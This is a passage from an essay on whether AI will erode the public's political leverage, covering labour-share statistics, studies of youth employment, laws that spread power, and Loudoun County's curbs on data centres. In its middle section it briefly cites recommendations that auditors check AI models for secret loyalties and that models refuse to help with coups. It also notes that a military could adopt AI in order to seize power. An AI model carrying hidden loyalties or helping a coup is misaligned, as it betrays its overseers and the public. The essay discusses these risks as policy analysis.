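The public may have longer to respond than the AI argument suggests. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). For example, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

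Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If that gap lasts, people will keep their leverage longest in jobs where success is hard to define, which include much of management and government.

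Figures on wages and jobs are harder to interpret. Workers in America's nonfarm businesses received 53.8% of output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began this series in 1947. The share was above 60% for most of the second half of the 20th century, and most of the decline came before ChatGPT was released. Trade, weaker unions and older kinds of automation probably explain much of the decline.

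In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed American payroll records and found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, had not suffered a similar fall. The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole labour market in October 2025 and found that the mix of occupations was not changing unusually fast.

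These two findings are compatible because young people in a few occupations make up a small part of the workforce. But both studies predate the much more capable models of 2026, so they can't show that change is still slow. Even 53.8% is far above the 10% in the strike example.

Slow change in the wider economy also wouldn't prevent a coup. An army or security service could adopt AI long before hospitals and law firms did, particularly if it feared a rival country would do so first.

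### Laws passed while people are still needed

If the public's leverage is going to shrink, it makes sense to use it now. While governments still need voters, voters could get laws passed in the hope that those laws will bind owners and rulers later. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, for example, that developers make their models refuse to help with coups, that auditors check models for secret loyalties, and that no single person control the most powerful systems.

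A law by itself may not be enough. The planters of the American South kept their power despite the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which since 1870 has banned states from denying people the vote because of race. The people it protected had too little actual power to make officials obey it. The amendment did eventually help them, because Congress relied on it to pass the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

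Laws that spread power should therefore last longer than laws that only give orders. A rule requiring several independent officials to approve the use of military AI creates people who can refuse. A public fund that pays a yearly dividend creates recipients who will object to cuts, as Alaskans did. Neither is certain to survive, but a government would have to overcome opposition to get rid of either one, whereas it can let an ordinary regulation lapse by understaffing the regulator.

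### The step that carries the most weight

The argument depends most on the claim that people lose political power once rulers and owners no longer need them. But people could keep that power even if AI took over nearly all paid work, if voters could still remove a government and if officials, human or artificial, still obeyed the new one. The oil research gives some support to the claim for dictatorships but very little for established democracies.

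The best evidence against the claim that AI removes the public's leverage would be a democracy in which AI companies paid most of the taxes, labour earned only a small share of income, and voters still took profit or control from the owners. No such country exists yet, but Loudoun County in Virginia is a very partial example. It has the world's largest concentration of data centres, which provide more than a third of the county's general revenue. In March 2025, after years of complaints from residents, its elected board ended developers' automatic right to build new data centres on certain land and began requiring a public hearing and a vote for each one.

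Loudoun's residents still have jobs and are among the richest in the country, so the county is only a test of whether a government can restrict the companies that fund it. A harder test would be a government that had lost most of its tax revenue from wages and faced threats from the owners of AI systems to stop funding public services. If that government repeatedly gave in, even though large majorities objected and the party in power changed several times, the argument that AI removes the public's leverage would be much stronger.
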